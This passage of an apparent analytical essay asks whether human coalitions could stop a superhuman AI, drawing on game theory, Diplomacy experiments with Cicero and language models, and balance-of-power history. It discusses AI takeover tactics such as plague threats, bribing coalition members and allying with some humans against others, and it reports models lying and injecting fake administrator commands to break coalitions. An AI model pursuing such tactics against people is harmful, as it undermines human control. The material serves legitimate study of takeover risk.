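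In Christiano's scenario, the human groups have their own AI systems, which can copy a hostile AI's investment strategy and pay the profits into a different account. He therefore thinks the most likely reason for the assumption to fail is that people learn to build very capable AIs before they learn to make them pursue human goals. People would then have no AI they could use to copy the hostile one.

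He lists ten other ways the assumption might fail, several of which would matter in a struggle for power. Humans are physically fragile, so an AI could threaten them with an engineered plague that would do it no direct harm, although the AI might depend on machinery that humans could damage. Humans are also open to persuasion. They could protect themselves by cutting off contact with anyone who might manipulate them, but they would lose a lot by doing so, and many would refuse.

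Some threats are hard to copy because the two sides want different things. A minority with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of everything. The majority can't usefully make the same threat if it cares more than the minority does about the world surviving.

People also spend most of their resources on living. If the AI devotes all of its 1% to gaining future influence and the humans devote a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total effort. Finally, AIs might combine their efforts more efficiently than humans can, in which case the humans could not form 99 groups that are each as effective as the AI. Christiano expects people to handle this problem reasonably well, and he treats the whole assumption as a plausible default whose failures are worth studying.

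Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, adds the case of "locusts", competitors that want only to spread. They would burn up a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, and anyone who wanted the galaxy for some other purpose could match their speed only by giving up that purpose. Both sides in an ordinary arms race would prefer to have fewer weapons, so they might agree to limits, but locusts would have no reason to agree.

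### Where superhuman skill breaks the proof

These exceptions mostly concern what people want or how they can be hurt. A large gap in ability is a more basic problem because it undermines the first two steps of the copying proof, which require the humans to know the AI's strategy and be able to carry it out.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's assumption, illustrates both conditions. An investment fund may be unable to copy a competitor because the competitor keeps its methods secret. Even if the fund learns that the competitor uses a machine-learning model, it may have no engineers who can build one. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo chooses moves by searching through a huge number of continuations, and a person who understood this perfectly still couldn't do the search in her head.

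In Taylor's model, both conditions are easy to meet because the players choose actions from a list, and choosing red takes no skill. In a struggle for power, useful actions would include designing a weapon or persuading a government. A more capable AI would have options that the humans lack, so the game would no longer be symmetric. Taylor was thinking of a world where most powerful AI systems share human values and a minority don't, so the players on both sides could be about equally able. She acknowledges that copying would be difficult even there, because a good move depends on a player's circumstances. A copier would need to adopt its rival's method for turning circumstances into plans.

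The essay describes one way around the problem. A person can run a strategy without understanding it if they have a sufficiently detailed description, such as a program's complete code and data. Humans with a copy of the AI could therefore match its abilities if the copy worked for them, but getting it to work for them is the problem that worries Christiano most.

In principle, united humans who understood the game completely wouldn't need to know the AI's strategy. If they act as a single player, the game has only two sides, so von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies. Combined with Taylor's result, it implies that five humans have a joint plan that holds the AI to an average of 1/6 whatever it does. The hidden coin toss in the earlier three-player game was a plan of this kind. However, the humans would have to work out the plan, coordinate its random choices in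 secret, and know every fact that affects the outcome, and a superhuman AI would probably be better at all three.

So numbers protect a united majority against opponents of similar ability, but the argument from alliances works only if they also protect humanity against a superior one. Humans might still win by other means, such as by cutting off the AI's electricity while they control the power stations. The case for their winning would then rest on that particular advantage and not on the theorem.

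### The alliance dilemma

Players must form a coalition before they can use any of these strategies. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) explains why two players may fail to ally even when both would gain from it.

They start from the social dilemma, a standard type of two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Four payoffs define it:

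- R is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- P is what each gets if both defect.
- S is what a player gets for cooperating while the other defects.
- T is what a player gets for defecting while the other cooperates.

The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, and at least one of two other conditions holds. If T > R, a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates, which Hughes and colleagues call greed. If P > S, a player who expects betrayal does better to defect too, which they call fear. The dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation earns the pair more than one exploiting the other.

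An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma between two players in a larger zero-sum game, given what the other players are doing. Hughes and colleagues illustrate it with two three-player games. In both games, each player chooses 0 or 1, and the three divide a prize of 1. If all three choose the same number, each gets a third.

Matching is the earlier game from von Neumann and Morgenstern with the scores rescaled, so that the odd one out gets nothing and the other two players get half the prize each. In Odd One Out, a player whose choice differs from the other two players' choices wins the whole prize.

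Suppose Ann always chooses 0. In Matching, Bob and Carol cooperate by both choosing 1, which shuts Ann out. In Odd One Out, they cooperate by both choosing 0, which stops her from winning outright. Their payoffs are as follows.

| Game | R (both cooperate) | S (cooperate alone) | T (defect alone) | P (both defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

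In Matching, the obstacle to an alliance between Bob and Carol is each one's fear that the other won't join. If Bob sides with Ann by choosing 0, he gets at least a third. If he chooses 1, he gets half when Carol does the same and nothing when she doesn't. Since T and R are equal, neither gains by betraying the other, so talking beforehand might be enough to unite them.

A conversation is less likely to work in Odd One Out, where the obstacle is greed. If Carol chooses 0 as agreed, Bob can triple his payoff by choosing 1. If both are tempted and choose 1, Ann is the odd one out and takes everything. Bob and Carol do best if one chooses 0 and the other 1, taking turns, so that each averages half the prize and Ann gets nothing. But whoever chooses 0 gives up that round's prize and has to trust the other to take a turn at choosing 0.

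A cleverer Ann could make Matching harder too. Suppose she credibly offers to give 1/10 to anyone who sides with her. If Bob accepts while Carol chooses 1, he gets 6/10, more than the half he would get from the alliance. Ann keeps 4/10, but would get nothing if the alliance succeeded. Before the offer, players had only fear as a reason to abandon the alliance, and now they also have greed. An AI that bargains well could tempt members of a human coalition in the same way, as long as it had something to offer and people believed its promises.

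### How often the dilemma arises

Hughes and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions per player. In each game, they gave one player 11 different fixed policies in turn, ranging from never choosing action 0 to always choosing it, and checked whether the other two players faced a dilemma. At least one policy produced a dilemma in 54% of the games and a strict dilemma in 12%. Dilemmas were more common when the fixed player's behaviour was more predictable.

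When one player always takes the same action, a dilemma arises if the odd one out always gets more than a third of the prize, as in Odd One Out, or always gets less than a third, as in Matching. If payoffs are drawn the way Hughes and colleagues drew them, five games out of nine (about 56%) should contain a dilemma. Dilemmas like the one in Odd One Out should be four times as common as those like the one in Matching.

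The 54% figure shows that alliance dilemmas are common when payoffs are drawn at random, without anyone having to construct them carefully. It does not estimate how often they arise in politics, where payoffs are not random. The count is generous in that a game qualifies even if only one of the 11 policies creates a dilemma, but a clever opponent could look for that policy and adopt it.

Selfish play doesn't always favour the strongest player. Amengual and Toral explain in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* that the best shot in a three-way duel can be the most likely to die, because the other two each do best to aim at him. The worst shot can then have the best chance of winning, as *Distribution of winners in truel games* shows. Whether weaker players need an agreement to restrain a stronger one therefore depends on the payoffs.

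### Programs that failed to ally

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether programs trained by reinforcement learning could escape the dilemma. Such a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. Two of these programs played Matching and Odd One Out against a third player that always took the same action.

In Matching, the learners ended up siding with the fixed player and got a third each instead of half. In Odd One Out, they tended towards never matching the fixed player, which gave the fixed player the whole prize. Suppose the fixed player always chooses 0 and Carol chooses 0 with probability y. Bob then earns y on average by choosing 1 but only y/3 by choosing 0. So as long as Carol sometimes chooses 0, Bob learns to exploit her by choosing 1, and she learns to exploit him in the same way.

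The fixed player had no skill and gained only because the other two couldn't cooperate. This weakens premise 1 of the argument from alliances, that players who are allowed to ally tend to unite against the strongest. They may not unite if each does better by defecting.

The second experiment used a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of her own colour. On her turn, she must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

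If everyone discards, all three finish with nothing and get a third of the prize each. Two players who give each other all their chips finish with five each and get half. But if Carol gives Bob her last chip and he then discards his, he finishes with five chips to her four and wins the whole prize. If she expects this, she has no reason to give him her last chip. The same reasoning can then apply to each earlier chip, so the two may never start exchanging.

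Three independent learners soon stopped giving chips altogether. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a simple program that copied whatever one of the remaining learners did, that learner began to give chips and shared the prize with the program. So the learners didn't become reliable partners for each other, even though they could benefit from having one.

These were small programs that started with no knowledge and could not talk. People bring habits, reputations and conversation to the same problem, and Hughes and colleagues say humans are good at overcoming it, largely through mutual trust. The experiment is evidence about what happens without those things, so it doesn't show that human groups would fail in the same way.

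### What contracts changed

Hughes and colleagues then gave the programs a way to make binding contracts. On each turn, a program could name a partner, an action it promised to take and an action it wanted in return. If two programs made matching offers, the game forced both to keep the bargain.

When two learners could make contracts and the third could not, the two consistently shared the prize and the third got nothing. When all three could make contracts, they competed to avoid being the one left out. Their results became more erratic during training, and they discarded fewer chips. Players who signed more contracts to give chips tended to finish with more chips.

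In another version, players could break their promises. A player who didn't do what it had promised within six turns received a penalty of 1, equal to the whole prize. Learners act at random at first, so they would have broken their promises, been penalized and learned to avoid contracts. The researchers therefore made them sign some contracts during training. The learners first signed contracts to discard chips, and only later discovered that contracts to give chips were beneficial. They eventually formed two-player alliances, but gave fewer chips than under binding contracts. Hughes and colleagues think this is because some players still broke their promises, which left some of the original fear and greed in place.

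The result supports the argument from alliances, since it shows that enforceable promises can turn players who never cooperate into effective allies. But the argument also needs a reliable enforcer. In the experiment, software either enforced every contract perfectly or punished every breach. States have no authority above them that could do this reliably, and in a contest with an AI, the enforcer would also have to be safe from the AI's interference.

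Contracts also don't determine who allies with whom. In the version with three contract-makers, any two could shut out the third. If an AI can make believable promises, it can use them to ally with some humans against others, and it might be a more attractive partner than a government whose policy could change after the next election. People have more reason to choose each other if the AI can't make such promises.

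Gifting ends after 15 turns, so the allies never have to deal with each other afterwards. In a contest with no fixed end, they also have to consider what happens after they win. Suppose three players have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, the stronger side always wins, and the winners can then fight each other. The two weaker players can defeat the strongest by 7 to 5, but the player with strength 4 can then defeat her former partner. The weakest player does best if nobody is eliminated, so she may help contain the leader but refuse to help destroy him. A small country invited into a coalition against an AI might reason the same way about the large country leading it, and the AI could offer to protect the small country.

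## How AI fares in games of negotiation

The programs in Hughes and colleagues' experiments learned to ally only when software enforced their promises. Diplomacy players can break any promise they make to each other, but they need allies so badly that they keep making deals. This makes the game a better test of how much an AI can gain where anyone may ally with anyone.

### The rules that make allies necessary

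Each of the seven players in Diplomacy controls a European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Every power starts with three or four centres. Each centre can maintain one army or fleet, so a power that captures a centre can build another unit, and a power that loses a centre may have to disband a unit. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. The survivors can also agree to a draw, and in games with a time limit players score according to the centres they hold at the end.

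A turn has three steps.

1. The players negotiate in private, two at a time.
2. They all write orders for their units without seeing what the others have written.
3. The orders take effect at the same moment, under fixed rules that involve no dice.

In Diplomacy, an army that attacks alone is only as strong as the army defending the province, so the attack fails. If a second unit supports the attack, it succeeds by two to one, unless the defender has support as well. The supporting unit can belong to another player. A power with three units and several neighbours can't guard its borders and attack in strength at the same time, so it usually needs another player's support. That player's promise isn't binding, and they may order something different a few minutes later. Since only one player can win outright, each ally also knows that the other will eventually have a reason to turn on them.

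A game between language models (programs such as ChatGPT that generate text) shows how a deal can go wrong. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, in which a model called Kimi-K2 played France and a smaller model played Italy. In the autumn of 1906, France complained that Italian armies in Tyrolia and Venice were threatening Munich, and demanded that Italy pull them back to Trieste and Rome. In return, France offered to move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss demilitarizing the Alps. It threatened to send all its armies south if Italy refused.

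Italy complied in full with the bargain, under which it had accepted a French army's move into Tuscany, next to Rome. In the spring of 1908, France decided to send that army into Rome. Kimi-K2 wrote in its private notes that the move would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and that a nearby French fleet could support it.

### Cicero and its human opponents

In 2022, researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. They included Noam Brown, one of the two builders of the poker program Pluribus. Their paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explains why they couldn't train Cicero just by having it play against itself, as Brown had trained Pluribus. An earlier Diplomacy program trained that way was superhuman in two-player versions of the game, but it played poorly against several humans, even when nobody could talk, because it had learned habits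 that potential human allies didn't expect.

A training method that produced a winning poker player failed in a game where other players could choose whom to help. This is evidence against premise 3 of the argument from poker, that a contest for power is similar to poker in the ways that matter.

Cicero therefore learned from people as well as from self-play. Its training data included about 40,000 human games with nearly 13 million messages.

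1. It predicted the orders each player was likely to give, on the assumption that each player maximizes u − λD. Here u is how well the player can expect to do, D measures how far the player departs from what people usually do on such a board after such a conversation, and λ sets the weight on human habits.
2. It chose orders of its own that did well against those predictions.
3. Before writing to someone, it settled on a plan for both of them. Its own half was what it currently intended to do. The other half was whichever of the recipient's likely moves would help Cicero most.
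4. A language model turned the plan into a message. Filters then removed many drafts that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away something an enemy could use.
5. It revised its plans after every message it sent or received.

Cicero based each message on its planned moves, so its messages mostly described its current plans accurately, although it could change those plans later. It did not account for how a message might affect its relationship with another player several turns later.

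Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Meta reports an average of 130 messages sent per game. Scores in a game add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. Cicero averaged 25.8%, about 1.8 times that equal share, and the humans averaged 12.4%. The equal share is a better comparison than the humans' average, which falls whenever Cicero's rises.

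Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. So it played at a very strong human level, but it did not do better than every human in the league.

Its opponents did not know they were facing an AI. The website had told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told them that a program was playing in these games. No message during a game showed that anyone suspected it, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

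### Tactics or persuasion

A player can do well at Diplomacy by planning better moves or by talking others into helping. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which explained Cicero's success. They ran 24 new games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. By luck alone, they would win 20 or more about once in a hundred such series. The supply centre counts are more informative. With each of the seven powers, Cicero finished with more centres on average than humans did. The gap ranged from 0.2 centres for Italy to 6.9 for Austria-Hungary. Averaged across the powers, Cicero held 6.0 centres and the humans 3.3.

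To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and recorded Cicero's internal plans. They counted an attempt as successful if one player suggested a move that another had not planned and the other player then made it. People and Cicero made such attempts in about 8% of their messages. The table shows how often the attempts succeeded.

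| Who was persuading | With a human | With Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

When trying to persuade a human player, people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero. Some of this gap may be due to distrust rather than weaker arguments, since the players knew that at least one opponent was a program.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games, the three could write freely. In others, only their messages about game actions got through, and in others the software replaced their messages with random lines from old games. The best kind of communication gained a copy 0.2 supply centres over random lines, which was indistinguishable from zero. Playing France instead of Russia, a middling power, gained it 2.8. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and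 AI*, an article about the research, concludes that negotiation contributes little to Cicero's skill.

That conclusion seems right for Cicero but doesn't extend to Diplomacy in general. Copies of Cicero rarely adopted each other's suggestions, so it's unsurprising that better messages didn't help them. People are easier to persuade, so talk may matter more when they play each other.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect of negotiation on players' results in about 4,000 games between humans. They used a language model to label eight tactics in the players' messages, including reasoning, compliments and apologies. Players tended to gain more centres in years when they used any of these tactics. Discussion of specific moves had the strongest correlation with gains, but at 0.24 it accounts for only about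 6% of their variation. Winners also used the tactics more often than losers who held the same number of centres. These correlations don't show that the talk caused the gains, because a player with a reliable ally probably both talks more and gains more.

One reply to the argument from alliances was that a superhuman AI would recruit allies better than anyone else. Cicero does not test this, because it succeeded without being especially persuasive. Its results show how much a player can gain from better tactics in a game where everyone is free to form alliances. A program that was also better than people at persuasion might win much more.

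### Language models and the value of skill

Cicero needed a purpose-built planning system, but software by Duffy and colleagues lets general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training. It describes the board in text, lists legal moves, passes messages between the players and then prompts each model for its orders.

Each ranked model played 20 games of Diplomacy as France. Copies of Devstral-Small, a small model, played the other six powers, so no humans took part. The games had three rounds of messages per turn and stopped at the end of 1925. The score adds the years a model survived, the supply centres it held at the end and, if it won outright, the years left to play. Surviving to the end earns 25 points, so the last column below subtracts 25 to show roughly what a model earned from centres and early wins.

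| Model playing France | Score | Score minus 25 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 16.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 4.4 |

Larger models generally did better. One exception was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which scored higher than a Qwen model with 235 billion, although their margins of error overlap. Scores also correlated positively (0.65) with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

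Mistral-Small is about the same size as the six opponents, so its 6 points are a rough guide to what France earns without an advantage in ability. The best model, o3, earned about 16 points. Players were free to form alliances, but this did not stop a more capable player from taking a much larger share than its rivals. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Premise 2 of the argument from alliances makes the narrower claim that alliances shrink the reward for being the better player. Testing it requires having the same players compete with and without negotiation, which Duffy and colleagues did for two models. When nobody could send messages, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With negotiation, the gap was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships with other players made it less willing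 to take their territory.

The drop of about 2.5 points is consistent with premise 2, but the evidence is weak. The reported p-values imply a standard error of nearly 3 points, so negotiation may have made no difference. Even if the drop is real, the leader may have restrained itself, whereas the argument depends on weaker players restraining it.

### Whether the others combine against a leading AI

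The evidence on this question is indirect because these studies concentrate on scores, messages and attitudes rather than on who attacked whom. Cicero's average score of 25.8% is compatible with its opponents uniting against it whenever it got ahead, but also with their being too busy fighting each other. In the later games, Cicero tended to gain supply centres as play went on, whichever power it played, except England, so late coalitions did not usually stop it. But most of the players who could have joined such a coalition were also copies of Cicero.

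In these games, each language model regularly rated its relationship with every other power on a scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). As a model gained centres, its ratings of the others usually fell steeply, while their ratings of it stayed closer to neutral. The model o3 remained on good terms with its neighbours even when it had a large army.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Language models often order their units to stay where they are, so Duffy and colleagues wrote instructions that pushed the models to attack, including a warning that holding still never wins. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won three games out of ten with basic instructions and nine out of ten with the most aggressive version, which also led it to capture nearly twice as many centres. If its rivals formed coalitions against it, those coalitions rarely worked.

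In three of the four models that Duffy and colleagues examined, more aggressive messages went with much worse relationships between the powers. Either could cause the other, since players also write more harshly to those they are already fighting. No style of communication was clearly the most successful.

In one game, a threatened player helped the leader instead of resisting. Kimi-K2, the model that bullied Italy, played Turkey, and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Turkey could still have defended itself, but it gave in, and Russia soon moved against Ankara as well. Just before it was eliminated, Turkey gave Russia information about Italy's plans. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model submits to stronger opponents, but they describe only one such game.

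These results give little support to premise 1 of the argument from alliances, that players tend to unite against the strongest. But they are weak evidence about people. Under basic instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59% of the time, and a player that passive may not detect a threat, let alone organize a response. Such models are more like the built-in opponents in Millidge's account of Civilization than the human players, who unite against the strongest in time.

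Duffy and colleagues also tested what a player can do once a coalition has formed against it. They set up a 1920 position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. A language model playing Turkey then had one turn of messages to improve its relationships, using a method the researchers assigned. They tried each method 20 times with each of three models as Turkey, while Mistral-Small played the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

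Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved almost nothing. Sincere apologies did noticeably better, as did lies, which worked 11% of the time. Inserting a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey worked 31% of the time. This trick exploits a weakness of language models and has no close equivalent for human governments. In the version of the study presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Duffy and colleagues limit their warning about manipulation to Mistral-Small and "possibly other models".

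The experiment measured ratings after only one turn, and a power that no longer calls Turkey an enemy may still attack it. Even so, messages alone sometimes weakened a coalition of six powers that had strong reasons to stay together.

Broken promises could also keep models from uniting. Duffy and colleagues had a language model identify promises in eight games for each of four models and judge whether the next orders kept them. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They usually kept promises to stay out of a conflict but broke most of their promises to support another player's units, the kind a coalition depends on. Not all of these broken promises were treachery, because the judge also counted failures to act. General-purpose models often make mistakes with the complicated orders that support requires, and those mistakes also leave the partner without support.

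Researchers could also look for coalitions in Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players trade resources and can refuse to trade with whoever is ahead. Duffy and colleagues cite work by Belle and colleagues (2025) showing that language models can play it when suitable software presents the game to them. A test of the argument from alliances would also have to compare how rivals treat the leader with how they treat a mid-ranked player.

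### What changes when players know there is an AI

Cicero's league opponents believed they were playing against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players in advance that a program would take part and asked them to guess which seats it held. The average F-score of the guesses rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed bots and people mistaken for bots.

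The final score is less impressive than it sounds. In a game with three humans, four of each person's six opponents are bots, so someone who labelled every opponent a bot would score 0.8 if the measure treats bots as the target. Scores still rose during the game, which suggests that people learned something, and players who had faced Cicero before did better than newcomers.

People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. They marked as lies 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of those to other humans. People wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, but the rate of lying was still clearly higher, at about 5% of messages to Cicero and 2% of messages to humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6%, a larger difference, because they divide both counts by all the messages that humans sent. They think that people lied to Cicero more because they expected it not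 to hold grudges.

Players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from humans. Yet an automated check found that Cicero broke commitments to humans in 0.76% of its messages, while humans broke commitments to each other in 1.5% of theirs. These rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments that the check flagged were real. In a survey after the games, about half of the responses disagreed that the player had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with about three in ten for other players.

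People who know that an AI is present may trust it less than its conduct deserves, which would make it harder for the AI to recruit allies. But Cicero kept winning, probably in part because it held most of the seats. In a game with three humans, a human who avoided the bots would have had only two possible allies.

In a game with one AI and six humans, each human would give up much less by avoiding the AI. Researchers could test whether humans would avoid it by running two sets of games with the same line-up and revealing the AI's seat only in the second. Comparing the 2022 league with the later games can't replace this experiment, because they differed not only in what the players knew but also in the number of bots, the length of the negotiations and the opponents.

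Writing style may also reveal that a player is an AI. Li and colleagues took 1,000 moments from human games and had three language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, reply to the other player's last message. The models used a different mix of tactics than humans did, and all three expressed fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance. Further training on messages from successful human players brought the models closer to human style, but these two differences largely remained. The models never played a full game, so it is unclear whether the training would help them win or pass for human.

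### Why poker winnings and Diplomacy scores don't share a scale

Comparing Pluribus's margin with Cicero's cannot show how much alliances reduce a skilled AI's advantage, because the two figures measure different things. Pluribus's 48 mbb/game is a rate of winning per hand, so its total winnings grow with the number of hands played, while Cicero's 25.8% is a share of a fixed prize and can never exceed 100%.

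To convert Pluribus's winnings per hand into a share comparable with Cicero's, we have to choose arbitrarily how many hands count as one game. Pluribus won about 4.8 chips a hand at a table where six players had 10,000 chips each. After one average hand, it would hold 10,004.8 of the 60,000 chips, almost exactly an equal share. The players in the experiment started each hand with fresh stacks, but if they had kept their winnings and Pluribus had gone on winning at the same rate, it would have held about 1.5 times an equal share after 1,000 hands and matched Cicero's 1.8 after roughly 1,700. Pluribus can therefore look much weaker than Cicero, equally strong or much stronger, depending on the number of hands chosen.

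The opponents also differed, since Pluribus faced elite professionals and Cicero faced members of an online league. A program can earn a larger share against weaker players without being any better, as the language models did against six copies of Devstral-Small. In Diplomacy, a lead also helps a player extend it, because a captured centre provides another unit with which to capture more, whereas the poker players began every hand with equal stacks.

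The effect of alliances is easier to measure within one game. Researchers could have the same people play Diplomacy against the same program, allow private talks in only half of the games, and score all of them the same way. Silent players can still support each other's units, so this comparison would measure the effect of talking, not of cooperation as a whole. A third set of games, in which players could not support each other's units, would show how much the program gains or loses when its rivals can cooperate at all.

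## How states have responded to a rising power

Experiments like these could show how much alliances matter in Diplomacy. They would be relevant to an AI takeover only if the players treat the leading player roughly as governments treat a state that is becoming dangerously strong. Political scientists have argued for decades about what governments do then, using evidence that goes back more than 2,600 years.

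### Balancing, bandwagoning and free-riding

Balance-of-power theory starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states from each other. A state strong enough to dominate the rest could take away their independence, so the others have good reason to stop it in time. They balance against the strongest or most threatening state by arming themselves, which the think tank Defense Priorities calls "internal balancing", or by forming alliances, which it calls "external balancing".

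Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern advocate of balance-of-power theory, held that it applies wherever states want to survive and no one rules over them. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes his remark that in international politics "success leads to failure", because a state that gathers too much power provokes the others to oppose it. If he is right, premise 1 of the argument from alliances, that players tend to unite against the strongest, also holds for governments.

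The strongest state doesn't always meet resistance. During the Cold War, most of Western Europe allied with the United States, although it was stronger than the Soviet Union. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states respond to threat, of which strength is only one part. A strong state is more threatening if it is nearby, its forces are suited to attack and its intentions seem aggressive. To Western Europeans, the Soviet Union looked worse on all three counts. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), Victoria Hui objected that the distinction between strength and threat makes no difference where strong states expand whenever they can, because strength is then itself a threat.

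States can also bandwagon, which means siding with the strongest or most threatening state instead of resisting it. A small country might do this because it fears its neighbour will overrun it before any ally arrives. Schweller stresses a different motive, profit. Italy entered the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was already collapsing and there seemed to be spoils to share. Each state that joins the leader makes it stronger and leaves fewer states to resist it, so bandwagoning tends to encourage more bandwagoning.

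Even states that want a rising power stopped may leave the work to others. Suppose five countries border the rising power, and whenever one of them spends 3 on resisting it, each of the five gains 1 in safety. If all five pay, each gains 5 for the 3 it spends and comes out 2 ahead. But a country that lets the other four pay comes out 4 ahead, and a country that pays alone loses 2. Each therefore prefers to free-ride, letting the others pay. This is the greed in Hughes and colleagues' alliance dilemma, with more players.

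Free-riding is less of a problem when one country has an unusually large stake. If resistance were worth 4 instead of 1 to one of the five countries, that country would contribute its 3 even if nobody else did. It might also pay the others to help.

### What counts of alliances can show

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, tested the theory on five centuries of great-power alliances. They examined whether more and larger coalitions formed against the leading power when power was more concentrated. They tested this separately for Europe, where the leader was the strongest land power, and for the world's oceans, where it was the strongest sea power.

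In Europe, states often formed coalitions against the leading power. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, add that such coalitions were frequent only against land powers that came close to dominating the continent. At sea, by contrast, coalitions were fewer and smaller when power was more concentrated, and great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

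Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, occupy territory and depose a government. Sea powers such as the Netherlands in the seventeenth century and Britain in the nineteenth had smaller armies and mainly wanted markets. Other great powers often resented the sea powers' terms of trade, but feared invasion more. An alliance with a sea power could bring them commercial benefits and support against a dangerous neighbour. Sea powers did worry each other. In a 2024 thesis, Izidor Janzekovic documents early modern states measuring their rivals' fleets and reacting when those fleets grew.

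These findings fit Walt's version of the theory better than Waltz's. They also suggest why no great-power coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War, even though its lead was larger than that of any earlier power.

Such counts don't measure how well balancing works. They include coalitions that lost as well as those that won, and they can miss cases in which an ambitious ruler held back because he expected a coalition. This count also covers only modern Europe and the wider system that grew out of it, in which no state ever conquered all the others.

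Elsewhere, conquest was common. Hui lists ancient India, the ancient Middle East and the classical Maya among the systems where one power eventually dominated. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) compared eight international systems that together span over 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Daniel Nexon's review of the debate, concludes that at most a weak version of the theory might be saved.

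So premise 1 holds for some leaders and not others. Where it does hold, the argument from alliances also needs the coalition to win.

### Seven coalitions against France

Between 1792 and 1815, revolutionary France and then Napoleon fought what historians usually count as seven coalitions. Britain backed nearly all of them. The table shows which of the three great powers of central and eastern Europe fought in each.

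| Coalition | Great powers besides Britain | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia | Prussia made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia | Russia withdrew, then Austria made peace |
| 1805 | Austria, Russia | France won at Austerlitz and Austria made peace |
| 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia | France crushed Prussia and made an ally of Russia |
| 1809 | Austria | France won at Wagram |
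| 1813–14 | Austria, Prussia, Russia | The allies took Paris and Napoleon abdicated |
| 1815 | Austria, Prussia, Russia | The allies won at Waterloo |

Austria, Prussia and Russia fought France together only from 1813, and then they won. But this doesn't prove that unity alone would have succeeded earlier, because Napoleon had just lost most of an enormous army in Russia.

Scholars disagree about whether other states balanced against France before Napoleon's defeat in Russia. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued in 1996 that they did not. In their view, France was an obvious threat and its opponents had far more resources, yet from 1798 until that defeat they mostly appeased Napoleon, joined him or kept out of the way. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replies that the wars should be seen as a single struggle that began in 1792. He argues that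 states sided with France after threats, bullying and defeats in battle, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they wanted.

Whiteneck is persuasive about motives, since Austria kept returning to the fight after losing. But for the argument from alliances, a state's motive for joining the leader matters less than the result. A state forced by defeat to join is as unavailable to the coalition as one that joined for profit, and France could use the troops of both.

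Whiteneck also explains why the coalition's superior resources were not enough. Its members had old territorial quarrels, while France had one government directing its forces. France could also move troops between fronts along short internal routes, conscript a mass army and draw on the countries it conquered. Britain contributed mainly its navy and its money. It could borrow on a scale that France could not, and it paid allies to keep fighting. Continental governments could also accept Britain's leadership more easily because it did not want their territory.

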